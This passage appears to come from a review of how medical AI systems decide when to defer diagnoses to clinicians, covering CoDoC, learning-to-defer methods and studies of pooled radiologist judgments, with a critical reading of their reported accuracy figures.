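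The preprint describes the first setting as improving sensitivity at "non-inferior" specificity, meaning specificity that is worse by no more than an agreed margin. The margin was five percentage points, which is large for screening because it would allow about 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 women. The actual loss was smaller. Compared with the first reader, this setting would find about 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and cause about 10 more false alarms, a trade that may well be worth making. The second setting improved on the first reader in both sensitivity and specificity while using 15% of her readings.

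CoDoC can also send cases to a double-reading process. The 2023 journal version, which has the same title, reports that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, while missing cancers at the same rate and reducing clinicians' work by 66%.

### A second manufacturer and a small tuning set

Smoothing should matter most when cancers are scarce, and Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues' results fit this. CoDoC and threshold search gave nearly identical results on the large British and tuberculosis datasets. CoDoC did better only on a small dataset from NYU Langone Health in New York, where the tuning set contained 26 cancers. The preprint gives the size of that set inconsistently, as 7,074 examinations in one place and fewer than 1,000 in another, but the number of cancers limits the fit. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred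 examples. In screening, a few hundred randomly chosen women would include only two or three with cancer, so a hospital would have to deliberately collect cancer cases.

The New York data also allowed a test of CoDoC with a model that another developer had built and trained on different images. A single radiologist had read each examination. CoDoC matched the radiologist's sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, while 53% of the examinations needed no reading by a radiologist. Recalls would have fallen from 159 to 88 per 1,000 women. The model alone had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%.

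This is the most impressive specificity gain in the mammography tests, and it suggests that the method does not depend on one company's software. The sensitivity figures are much less certain. They represent 29 and 26 cancers detected out of 30, so one more miss would lower sensitivity by more than three points.

The reference standard also favoured the radiologist. A case counted as cancer only if a biopsy within 120 days was positive, and women mostly have biopsies because a radiologist recalled them. If the radiologist missed a cancer that was found a year later, her normal reading would count as correct, and a model that had flagged the case would be charged with a false alarm. This may account for part of the model's apparent weakness, and therefore part of the benefit of handing cases to the radiologist.

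### Five tuberculosis products in Dhaka

A larger study dealt with a different decision, whether to give someone a laboratory test for tuberculosis. In many countries with a high burden of the disease, clinics take a chest X-ray first and give the more expensive laboratory test only to people whose X-ray looks suspicious. Several companies sell software that scores these X-rays. According to the Stop TB Partnership, everyone who scores above the software's threshold should receive a confirmatory test.

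The researchers used records of 23,954 people aged 15 or over who had come to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. All had received an X-ray and Xpert, a genetic test for tuberculosis, so the outcome was known even for people whose X-ray looked normal, which avoids the problem with the New York data. Three radiologists and five commercial products had assessed the X-rays independently. The researchers used half of the records for tuning and half for testing.

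| | Sensitivity, product alone | Specificity, product alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 68.3% |
| Product 2 | 89.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| Product 3 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Product 4 | 91.9% | 67.9% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| Product 5 | 92.8% | 69.1% | 91.8% | 71.7% |

The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. Deferral raised the specificity of the first three products by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 points and lowered their sensitivity by at most half a point. The journal version reports a 5–15% reduction in false positives.

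Products 4 and 5 gained as much specificity but lost 1.3 and 1.0 points of sensitivity. Any product can trade sensitivity for specificity without a radiologist by raising its threshold, and the researchers found no superiority over the products alone.

Even the real gains required many readings by radiologists. A radiologist had to read one X-ray in 2.9 with product 1, one in 3.7 with product 2 and one in 3.8 with product 3. Each needless laboratory test avoided therefore took at least 12 readings with product 1, 15 with product 2 and five with product 3. Whether this saves money depends on the local cost of a reading and a test, and the preprint leaves that question to further economic research.

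The products' average accuracy would not have predicted which of them gained most from deferral. Without deferral, product 2, product 3 and the radiologists were almost equally accurate, but deferral helped product 3 three times as much as product 2.

### How much could any score-based rule have gained?

A deferral rule may fail to help because of the rule itself, the tuning set or the score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested these explanations by changing CoDoC in two ways. First, they allowed up to ten separate deferral regions, so that the rule could defer, for example, cases with scores from 0.10 to 0.13 and from 0.40 to 0.55 but none in between. Second, they gave the rule an unfair advantage by fitting it to the same test cases on which they then measured it.

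A rule with that much freedom will pick up accidental patterns in the test data, so a rule fitted without that data can't be expected to do as well. Its result is therefore a ceiling for rules based on the score alone. The ceiling was clearly above the actual performance of products 1 to 3 but barely above that of products 4 and 5, the two best, so more tuning data or better cut-offs would have made almost no difference to those two.

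This ceiling is lower than that of the perfect router in the previous section. Suppose that 100 patients all score 0.60, and that the product is right on 70 of them and the radiologists on 60. A rule that uses only the score has to treat all 100 alike, so the best it can do is keep the product's answers and get 70 right. Suppose also that the radiologists are right on 20 of the 30 patients the product gets wrong. A perfect router would send those 20 to the radiologists and get 90 right. A rule with more information, such as the patient's age or the quality of the image, might pick out 10 of those 20 without losing any correct answers, and would get 80 right.

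So the result for products 4 and 5 shows that the score did not identify the cases where the radiologists had something to add. It doesn't show that there were no such cases, and nobody tested in Dhaka whether other information would have identified them.

In the British data, the diagnostic model had a much lower specificity than the first reader in women over 70. CoDoC didn't have patients' ages, but it deferred more of these women, presumably because their scores fell in the deferral region more often. That recovered much of the lost specificity, but the combination still didn't beat the reader. A rule that used age as well as the score could have sent the reader more of these women, or all of them.

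A hospital can run the ceiling test on its own records before adopting a deferral rule. A low ceiling is more informative than a high one because it rules out a useful gain from using the score alone. A high ceiling may partly reflect chance, especially if the records contain few patients with the disease.

### What has followed since 2023

Dvijotham and Cemgil describe their research as purely theoretical. No clinician worked under the rule, so the results, like the calculations by Agarwal and colleagues, depend on the assumption that readers would decide the deferred images just as they had before. The results were published in 2023, but the tests described above used X-rays and mammograms taken between 2012 and 2017, and manufacturers have had years to update their products.

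That assumption may be more likely to hold when a rule removes images with both low and high scores. If the model only cleared women with low scores, cancer would be much more common than usual among the remaining images, and readers might become quicker to recall women. Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among their deferred examinations as in the whole population, because the model also took over the most suspicious ones.

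Much of the later work tries to measure the model's confidence better. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) does this for lung nodules, small spots on CT scans that are usually harmless but may be cancer. A general-purpose language model takes a written description of the nodule's size, position, shape, edges and texture, and produces a confidence score for malignancy. Language models' confidence scores are not reliable probabilities when stated this way, so the researchers adjust them with Platt scaling, a formula with two numbers fitted to past cases. The aim is calibration, which means that about 30% of the nodules given a 30% probability are malignant.

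If the adjusted probability is far enough from 50%, the system keeps the language model's answer. Otherwise it sends the case to a specialised image model rather than to a clinician. The language model decided 76.5% of cases, and the whole system had an AUC of 0.92. Islam and colleagues cite an earlier image model that reached 0.957 on the same collection of scans, so the result is better evidence of how well a model can classify scans from written descriptions than of any gain from deferral. The saving in labour is also uncertain, because the descriptions use features that radiologists had rated.

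Islam and colleagues prove that the better calibrated the probabilities are, the closer their system comes to the best possible deferral decisions. Calibration matters a great deal for a rule with a fixed band around 50%, but much less for CoDoC, which learns from the tuning set how to treat each score and so does not need the scores to be true probabilities. Calibration methods such as Platt scaling also cannot raise the limit found in Dhaka, because patients who had the same score before scaling still share a score afterward, and the rule cannot distinguish between them.

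Two nodules may get the same average score, but a second measurement of the same image could separate them. Certain-Net, the image model that takes over the deferred cases in ConfTriage, uses one called Monte Carlo dropout. It analyses the image repeatedly, each time with a random part of the network switched off. If the results for a nodule vary widely from run to run, the model's overall result is less dependable. Islam and colleagues report that Certain-Net was 95.63% accurate on the 55% of nodules for which its certainty was highest. A deferral rule needs evidence of whether a radiologist would do better on the remaining 45%, which this figure does not provide.

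In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) address that comparison directly, for machine-learning models in general. Like CoDoC, their method leaves the existing model unchanged. They imagine reweighting the data twice, once so that cases the model handles well count for more, and once so that cases the expert handles well do. The ratio between a case's two weights indicates whether the model or the expert suits it better, and they train a separate program to estimate that ratio. The system defers when the estimate passes a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the share of cases deferred without retraining, so a hospital short of radiologists could temporarily send them fewer images.

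## How can a rule learn which reader suits which image?

In Dhaka, two of the five products had almost nothing to gain from any rule based on the score alone. But a rule can also use the image, which may be blurred or show unusual anatomy. It can use the name of the finding, since a model good at spotting fluid around the lungs may be poor at fractures. And it can use the identity of the reader who would take the case.

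Suppose a hospital checks equal numbers of X-rays for fractures and for collapsed lungs. Dr A is right on 90% of the fracture cases and 75% of the collapsed-lung cases, and Dr B is the other way round. Both average 82.5%, so sending every case to whichever of them is free gets 82.5% right. Sending fractures to Dr A and collapsed lungs to Dr B gets 90% right. Learning to defer can find such pairings from past cases, including ones nobody would think to write down.

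### The objective

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe what such a rule should minimise. If the model answers, the cost of a case is the model's error. If the rule defers, the cost is the reader's error plus a charge for the reader's time:

average cost = average over all cases of [(1 − *r*) × model's error + *r* × (reader's error + *c*)]

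Here *r* is 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest version, the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The charge *c* is in the same units, so a *c* of 0.05 means 20 readings count as much as one mistake. Designers can also make a missed cancer count more than a false alarm.

With these penalties, the best rule defers whenever the reader's chance of being right on that case exceeds the model's by more than *c*. If the model has an 80% chance of being right and the reader 85%, the rule should defer when a reading carries no penalty but not when *c* is 0.10. Nobody knows these chances for a new image, so the rule has to estimate them from a tuning set.

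### Why training needs a substitute

A neural network learns through many tiny adjustments to its internal numbers, each chosen to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A count of mistakes makes a poor loss because a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which adjustments would help.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that the problem is hard even in a very simple setting. Suppose one straight line separates the cases to defer from the cases to keep, another separates sick from healthy patients among those kept, and together the two lines make no mistakes. Even then, no fast method is guaranteed to find a pair of lines that does noticeably better than tossing a coin, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

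Researchers therefore train on a substitute loss that changes smoothly and leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides 100% between "sick", "healthy" and "defer", and the system acts on whichever gets the largest share. For each training case, the loss penalises a low share for the true diagnosis and, if the recorded reader was right, a low share for "defer" as well.

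Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain kind of image are sick, and that the reader diagnoses 80% of these patients correctly. Training pushes the three shares towards the proportions 70 to 30 to 80, which are 39% for "sick", 17% for "healthy" and 44% for "defer". The system therefore defers, which is correct because the model's best guess would be right only 70% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the substitute perfectly always leads to the correct choice, a property called consistency.

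Perfect minimisation assumes a network flexible enough to represent any rule, but real networks are limited, and medical datasets with both readings and outcomes are often small. Mozannar and colleagues built an artificial dataset on which a pair of straight lines could make no mistakes. None of the existing methods they tested, including the 2020 one, found a good pair, while their own substitute came close to zero errors. Unlike those methods, it lets the network either learn the diagnosis or defer when the reader is right, with no penalty for choosing one over the other.

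That freedom lets a small model concentrate on the cases the reader gets wrong. But the model may become poor at the cases it defers, which matters when no reader is available. Mozannar and colleagues offer an adjustable extra term that keeps the model learning from those cases.

### Leaving the diagnostic model alone

These methods train the diagnosis and the deferral together, which a hospital can't do with a locked commercial product. In two-stage training, the manufacturer trains the diagnostic model first, and the hospital then trains only a router, the part that decides who diagnoses each case. CoDoC works on the same principle, but its router uses only the diagnostic model's score.

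*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a two-stage loss that Mao and colleagues published in 2023. For each past case, the loss rewards the router for keeping the model's answer if the model was right. It also rewards choosing a reader, but less as the cost of that choice rises. A simpler method separately estimates each option's chance of being right and picks the option with the highest chance.

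Two-stage training cannot make the diagnostic model complement its readers, but it lets the hospital retrain only the router when its staff change.

### Choosing among named readers

The objective extends easily to several readers. Each reader has a separate error term and a penalty for being used, and the router picks the option with the lowest total. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also lets the router combine a reader's answer with the model's. With three readers, the router has seven options: the model alone, any one of the three readers, or the model together with any one of them.

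A hospital also has to limit how often the router uses its readers. The charge *c* limits this only indirectly, and Zhang and colleagues report that a small change to such a setting often produces a router that sends every case to the model or every case to people. Researchers commonly avoid this problem by ranking all the test cases afterwards and deferring the top share, but a clinic can't do the same because it would have to rank patients who haven't arrived yet.

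Mozannar and colleagues instead cap the share of cases that the rule may defer. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum share of cases for the model to handle alone and add a penalty when the router falls short of it. If the minimum is 60% and the router gives the model 45%, the penalty is the square of the 0.15 shortfall, multiplied by a weight that grows during training. Training therefore prioritizes accuracy early on and the workload target later.

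They tested the method on chest X-rays that three readers had checked for airspace opacity, with accuracies of about 89%, 94% and 80%. Averaged over every level of model use, from none to total, the system was 91.5% accurate. The best competing method that also chose among named readers reached 90.1%, and the best method that treated readers as interchangeable reached 88.6%. Distinguishing between readers evidently improved accuracy. The average doesn't show whether the system beat the most accurate reader, because it includes settings in which the model decided nearly every case.

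On a set of tissue images, one of the three pathologists was 99% accurate, and the router learned to choose that person. That choice was correct but not very useful, since a hospital could find its best pathologist without a router and couldn't send that person every case. The training labels are another weakness, because Zhang and colleagues had no confirmed diagnoses for training and instead computed a consensus from the readers' answers and the model's. A router trained this way can't learn to avoid a mistake that the readers and the model all make.

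### Why more readers can make training harder

Zhang and colleagues also increased the number of readers from two to six, using simulated readers and everyday photographs. Accuracy rose sharply with the third reader and then levelled off. The first three together covered every category of photograph, so the others added no new expertise.

More readers may also make training less effective. A network underfits when it fails to learn a pattern in its training data. In its survey of earlier research, *MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) links underfitting to training diagnosis and deferral together while penalizing deferral.

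The general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss may explain how this happens. It rewards each answer according to how far its penalty is below the largest one. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for a reading. When the reader was wrong, deferring has a penalty of 1.1, so a wrong diagnosis from the model no longer has the largest penalty. The loss then rewards the wrong diagnosis with a weight of 0.1, against 1.1 for the right one, and the network learns to distinguish less clearly between sick and healthy.

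Extra readers should add to the problem even when readings are free. If an image has an unmistakable diagnosis and the only reader is right 90% of the time, the shares settle at 53% for the diagnosis and 47% for deferring. With five such readers, each needs a separate share, so the diagnosis gets 18% and each reader gets 16%. The diagnosis still has the largest share, but its lead shrinks from about five percentage points to about two, so a smaller training error can give a reader the largest share.

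This follows from how the loss is calculated, but neither Zhang and colleagues' test nor Zhan's measures it directly. Two-stage training protects the diagnosis because the diagnostic model finishes learning before the router is trained. The router still has to tell more options apart, usually with fewer past readings from each reader.

### A third choice: a clinician who sees the model's answer

Sun and colleagues faced that shortage of readings when they used Collab-CXR, the public dataset of 324 chest X-rays from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Different radiologists had read different images, with up to ten radiologists per image. A separate router for each radiologist would have had too few examples, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into two composite readers, one with the model's help and one without. They used the 14 findings for which the model had also given predictions.

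Sun and colleagues' routers chose among three options for each finding: accept the model's answer, ask the clinician, or ask the clinician and show her the model's output. The paper calls the third option guidance. Showing the predictions had helped on some cases and hurt on others, so in principle a router might learn when to show them.

They compared four kinds of router, including a simple neural network and one trained with Mao and colleagues' loss, over 20 random splits of the data. They then repeated the work on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The table gives the best accuracy for each arrangement.

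| | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Clinician alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Clinician shown the model's output | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary deferral, two options | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Deferral with guidance, three options | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary deferral did no better than the model alone. Adding the third option raised accuracy to 97.5%, with the router deferring 38.2% of cases. Each of the three options was right about 92% of the time on its own, so the router would make about two-thirds fewer errors than always showing the clinician the model's output.

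The simple network did best, while Mao and colleagues' loss reached at most 94.4%. When its router also received image features tailored to each finding, that loss scored 92.0%, the same as the model alone, as would happen if the router hardly ever deferred.

### How far to trust the 97.5%

The simple network was 97.5% accurate when given only the name of the finding. Adding general image features lowered this to 94.4%, and adding features tailored to each finding gave 96.1%. A router given only the finding's name must make the same choice about that finding for every patient, so it amounts to a list of 14 entries, such as "fracture: accept the model's answer". The best result on real readings is therefore not evidence that a router can learn which reader suits which image. It suggests that a hospital might do well to choose a reader for each finding rather than for each image.

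The result is hard to explain even if the rule is treated as a list with one option for each of the 14 findings. The list's accuracy is then the average of the listed options' accuracies. The model averaged 92.0% and the clinician with guidance 92.3%. For a list that switches between those two to average 97.5%, their accuracies would have to differ by about 11 percentage points on a typical finding, with the model ahead on some findings and the clinician on others. That is a large difference for radiologists who could see the model's output, even though in Agarwal and colleagues' analysis it moved their probabilities less than a fifth of the way towards the model's.

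Some of the gain could come from switching to the clinician without guidance, but ordinary deferral could do that too and gained nothing. Sun and colleagues report that the model did better than the unaided clinician on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), an enlarged heart and fractures. Since their averages were almost the same, the clinician must have done better on other findings, and a simple list of which findings to send to each should have produced some gain. Sun and colleagues suspect that the ordinary router overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a small dataset. If so, part of the 5.5-point difference between the two methods comes from a training failure rather than the value of guidance.

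Agarwal and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experiment, that showing radiologists the model's prediction was rarely the best option. They concentrated on two broad findings, modelled individual radiologists and included the cost of their time, whereas Sun and colleagues used 14 findings, pooled readers and counted only accuracy. Each conclusion could be right for its own setting, but a hospital shouldn't treat the benefit of selective guidance as established.

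Plain accuracy is also a weak measure here, as it is in screening, because most findings are absent from most chest X-rays. The study doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, so most of the avoided errors might be false alarms.

The labour saving is uncertain too. The router decides each finding separately, so the 38.2% presumably counts decisions about findings, not whole images. If a list always sends five of the 14 findings to a clinician, she has to open every X-ray. The composite reader is a pooled opinion, so matching it could take several radiologists. Showing that the router works would not show that a pooled opinion is a better fallback than one reader.

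The dataset is also small, at 324 images. Dividing them in 20 different ways shows how much the result depends on the division, but not how the router would perform on new patients.

The larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, don't settle these doubts, because they contain real readings by unaided radiologists but none by radiologists who had seen a model's output. Sun and colleagues simulated both the model's answers and the guided readings by changing some of the correct answers, with a different error rate for each finding, set to resemble the pattern in Collab-CXR. The experiments on these collections therefore show what the routers can do if guidance works as the simulation assumes, but they don't test that assumption.

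### Was it the first test on real readings?

Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. Studies in this field have commonly used simulated readers, as Mozannar and Sontag did in their 2020 chest X-ray experiments.

But the claim is too broad. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested seven methods on about 4,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, using radiologists' recorded readings. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used recorded readings from the same source, along with the pathologists' answers. CoDoC, published in 2023, was also fitted to clinicians' recorded decisions, although it learns from the score rather than the image. The new part of Sun and colleagues' study seems to be a router that decides whether to show a clinician the model's output, fitted to real readings made with and without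 that output.

### Availability, workload and fairness

Another recent system, Zhan's router, is for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and which doctors can often recognise in photographs of the back of the eye. The router first decides whether to defer, then chooses among up to 12 readers, leaving out any who are unavailable for that image. Besides the model's output, it uses the shape of the optic nerve head, the quality of the photograph and a measure of how much the photograph differs from the training images.

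On 899 test images, accuracy rose from 75.5% for the model alone to 96.0% with the router, which deferred 43.7% of cases. Specificity rose from 72.5% to 97.3%, but sensitivity fell from 93.2% to 88.7%. Those rates imply about 190 fewer false alarms, but six more missed cases among the 133 patients with glaucoma. Under Zhan's formula, which weights a missed case more heavily than a false alarm, the router is still better than the model alone. It might not be better for a screening programme that gives missed cases even more weight.

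The workload tests are perhaps more useful. When Zhan allowed the router to defer at most 25% of cases, it deferred 20% and was 89.7% accurate. With a limit of 40%, it deferred 34% and reached 94.2%, and higher limits added less than one percentage point of accuracy. In another test, Zhan removed the penalty for using readers' time and the penalties that spread work among them. The router then deferred 96% of cases and was slightly less accurate than the full version.

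Without the penalties for concentrating work, the router gave the busiest reader 49% of the workload it assigned to people. With them, the share was 37%, and accuracy in this test hardly changed.

Many of the readers' decisions behind these figures are artificial. Of the three image collections, only the one from India includes real glaucoma decisions, made by five ophthalmologists. In the Chinese collection, seven experts had outlined parts of the optic nerve head, and Zhan used a statistical model to turn the outlines into likely diagnoses. The third collection, from Singapore, has no decisions by individual readers, although the router deferred about 80% of its images.

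*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that a model may be less accurate for some groups of patients. Its system, PecMan, trains a separate model for each group, such as men and women. A router then chooses one or more of these models, a clinician, or both. PecMan needs to know each patient's group only during training, whereas an earlier method by Madras and colleagues needed this information when making a decision.

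On four collections of skin, breast and chest images, PecMan balanced accuracy, equality between groups and clinician time better than the methods it was compared with. But all of its clinicians were simulated. The researchers gave them accuracies of 92% to 98% and scattered their errors at random, except that they made them less accurate on mammograms of women aged 55 or under. Real readers' errors cluster on particular kinds of image, and a router needs to learn those clusters. Because the simulated errors were mostly random, PecMan could learn where its own models were weak but almost nothing about where a clinician would be weak. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation doesn't fully reflect clinical behaviour and name tests with real readers as a next step.

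## How much more accurate are groups of clinicians than single readers?

Readers' errors cluster, which a router can exploit, but the clustering also limits how much clinicians gain by combining their answers. If clinicians erred at random, a vote would correct most of their mistakes, but when they err on the same images, it can't correct the error and may make it more likely.

### Three readers and a vote

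Suppose three radiologists read an image independently, each has an 80% chance of being right, and the majority's answer stands. The group is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

- all three right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%
- exactly two right: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%

Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question about a scan, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of cases, where the 3 is included because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which removes nearly half of a single reader's errors. *Crowdsourcing in medical research* traces this kind of reasoning to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

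By the same calculation, a majority vote is less accurate than a single reader on images that mislead most readers. If each of three radiologists has only a 40% chance of being right, all three are right 6.4% of the time and exactly two are right 28.8% of the time, so the majority is right 35.2% of the time. That falls to 31.7% with five readers and 26.7% with nine.

### How shared errors shrink the gain

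A radiologist who is right 80% of the time overall is more likely to be right on easy images than on hard ones, which reduces the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose that four images in five are easy and each reader has a 90% chance of being right on those, while the fifth is hard and each has a 40% chance. Each reader's average is still 80%. If three readers judge the images without consulting each other, the majority is right on 97.2% of the easy images and 35.2% of the hard ones, or 84.8% overall. This gain of 4.8 percentage points is half what it would be if each reader had an 80% chance on every image.

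| Readers voting | Every image equally hard | Four easy images to one hard one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| Very many | 100% | 80.0% |

The last column peaks at five readers. Beyond that, each extra reader barely improves accuracy on the easy images and makes the group more likely to be wrong on the hard ones. A very large group would get every easy image right and every hard one wrong, so its overall accuracy would be no better than a single reader's.

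A hospital that has two independent readings of each image and a reference standard can check for this problem by counting how often both readers are wrong. If each reader is wrong on 20% of images and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 8% in the mixed example.

### Groups drawn from 101 radiologists

In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 American mammograms that 101 radiologists made as part of a test. A computer drew groups of up to 15 radiologists at random, 2,500 times for each group size, and combined the answers they had already given, without the group members ever meeting.

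The researchers compared three voting rules. The first was a simple majority. The second was a quorum, in which a woman was recalled if the share of readers voting for recall reached a threshold, which did not have to be half. The third was a quorum that gave more weight to better readers' votes.

A quorum helps when even good readers miss a disease more often than not. Suppose that readers catch a faint kind of cancer 40% of the time and recall 5% of healthy women. With five independent readers, a majority vote would catch 32% of these cancers, fewer than one reader would. A quorum of two votes would catch 66% and recall only 2.3% of healthy women, better than one reader on both measures. The threshold has to lie between the two rates, so choosing it requires knowing roughly what they are, which a majority vote does not.

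On average, single radiologists in the test caught 76.2% of cancers and recalled 33.6% of healthy women. Groups using a majority vote, a quorum or a weighted quorum caught more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, and the average group beat its own best member. The gains levelled off at around nine readers. The weighted quorum was the most accurate overall, slightly ahead of the plain quorum, and the majority vote was the least accurate of the three.

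Depending on its threshold, a group of five could either catch 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms as one radiologist, or cut false alarms to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers. These gains are large, but well short of what they would be if the readers' errors were independent. A simple majority of five independent readers with the same average rates would catch 91% of cancers while recalling only 21% of healthy women.

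The gain may be smaller in real screening programmes. Readers there recall around 5% of women, not a third, so a group has far fewer false alarms to remove.

Results were similar for skin lesions. In *Detection accuracy of collective intelligence assessments* (2015), 122 medical professionals made 16,029 evaluations. In one part of the study, individuals caught 83% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless lesions, while groups of three caught 91% and flagged 14%. If those groups decided by majority, independent errors would have given 92% and 8%. By that comparison, the groups caught almost as many cancers as expected but reduced false alarms by only a third as much as expected, presumably because some harmless lesions look alarming to everyone.

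Pooling doesn't always reduce both false negatives and false positives. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that majority votes of three readers on spinal MRI scans significantly raised sensitivity but not specificity under one way of classifying the findings.

### When the best reader beats the group

Some groups in the mammogram study would have done better to follow one member, though the averages don't show this. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) examined how such groups differ from those that benefit from pooling their judgments. They used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*. They tested majority voting and using the most confident doctor's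 answer.

Groups of doctors were more accurate than their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best doctor alone. This held across different group sizes, whether the best doctor was outstanding or mediocre.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the group's best reader. Suppose one radiologist is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time. If the colleagues are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 95.2% of the time. The break-even point is 75%. Below that, the colleagues outvote the best reader more often when she is right than when she is wrong.

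Weighting the votes by accuracy can avoid this loss, and the review *Making better decisions in groups* often recommends it. Wolf and colleagues gave each reader a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the reader's accuracy. A reader who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so two of the weaker readers together can't outvote the stronger one. The weighted vote in that group of three therefore always matches the best reader's, and the hospital pays for two other readings that never change the result.

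It also requires an estimate of each reader's accuracy, which is hard to measure in screening. Readers in England must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At the rate English centres find cancer, about 43 of those mammograms would come from women who have it. If a reader catches 80% of these cancers, the margin of error on her sensitivity is about 12 percentage points either way, so a year's results can't reliably distinguish a reader who catches 75% of cancers from one who catches 85%. A test set with a higher proportion of cancers would measure accuracy faster, though people may read a test differently from routine screening mammograms.

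Comparing a group with its best member is also a harsh test, since most patients don't get the best reader. In the group with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, a patient who gets whoever is free has a 76.7% chance of a right answer, ten points lower than with the group's vote. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021) argue that pooling is also fairer. Professionals differ in how accurate they are and in how readily they say yes, and pooling reduced both differences in cancer diagnosis, so a patient's result depends less on who reads the images.

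Outside imaging, pooling diagnoses can make up for a lack of specialist training. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined physicians' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for written cases. Groups of non-specialists were more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

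### Counting confidence as well as votes

A vote counts a hesitant "no" the same as a certain one. Suppose three radiologists put the chance of cancer at 95%, 40% and 30%, because only the first noticed a small distortion near the edge of the breast. They would vote two to one against recall, but averaging their estimates gives 55%, which would lead to recall.

Readers are prone to this kind of disagreement on large images, since each may look closely at different parts. According to an abstract quoted on Deric Bownds' MindBlog (2017), averaging people's confidence worked better than majority voting when they searched large images. The researchers expect the same result wherever only a few people have the relevant expertise and those people differ from one decision to the next.

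Averaging readers' estimates requires every reader to give a number and to mean roughly the same thing by it. A radiologist who says 90% whenever she is fairly sure will sway the average more than colleagues who say 65% when equally sure. Designers can correct for this only if they have past cases from each reader.

The rule that follows the most confident reader needs only two people and no tie-breaker, but it fails on the same images as the majority vote. The Psychologist, a British magazine, gives the example of asking whether Zurich or Bern has more inhabitants. Most people choose Bern because it is the capital, but Zurich is larger. On questions like this, the less confident partner is more likely to be right.

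*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* found the same pattern among medical experts who had judged the same cases twice, months apart. When an expert's two diagnoses conflicted, taking the more confident one improved accuracy on "kind" cases, which most experts get right, and reduced it on "wicked" ones, which most get wrong. Nobody knows beforehand which kind a new case is. Disagreement between experts is still a useful warning, because each expert was less confident about the cases that divided the group, even without knowing the others' diagnoses, and was more likely to change a diagnosis on the second reading when less confident in it.

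### Deciding together

All these groups were formed by mathematically combining separate readings. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019), radiologists decided together. Thirteen radiologists, in one group of seven and one of six, first worked alone, estimating the probability that each of 50 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. Each group then judged the same images together through Swarm, an online platform modelled on how honeybees choose a nest site. On Swarm, supporters of rival options compete in real time until one option has enough support.

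| Share of X-rays judged correctly | Group of seven | Group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 75% | 78% |
| Majority vote | 78% | 80% |
| Averaged probabilities | 80% | 80% |
| Deciding together on the platform | 84% | 84% |

Voting helped only by reducing false alarms. Specificity rose from 82% to 90% in the larger group and from 88% to 93% in the smaller one, while sensitivity barely changed in the larger group and fell from 63% to 60% in the smaller one. On the platform, both groups reached a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 93%.

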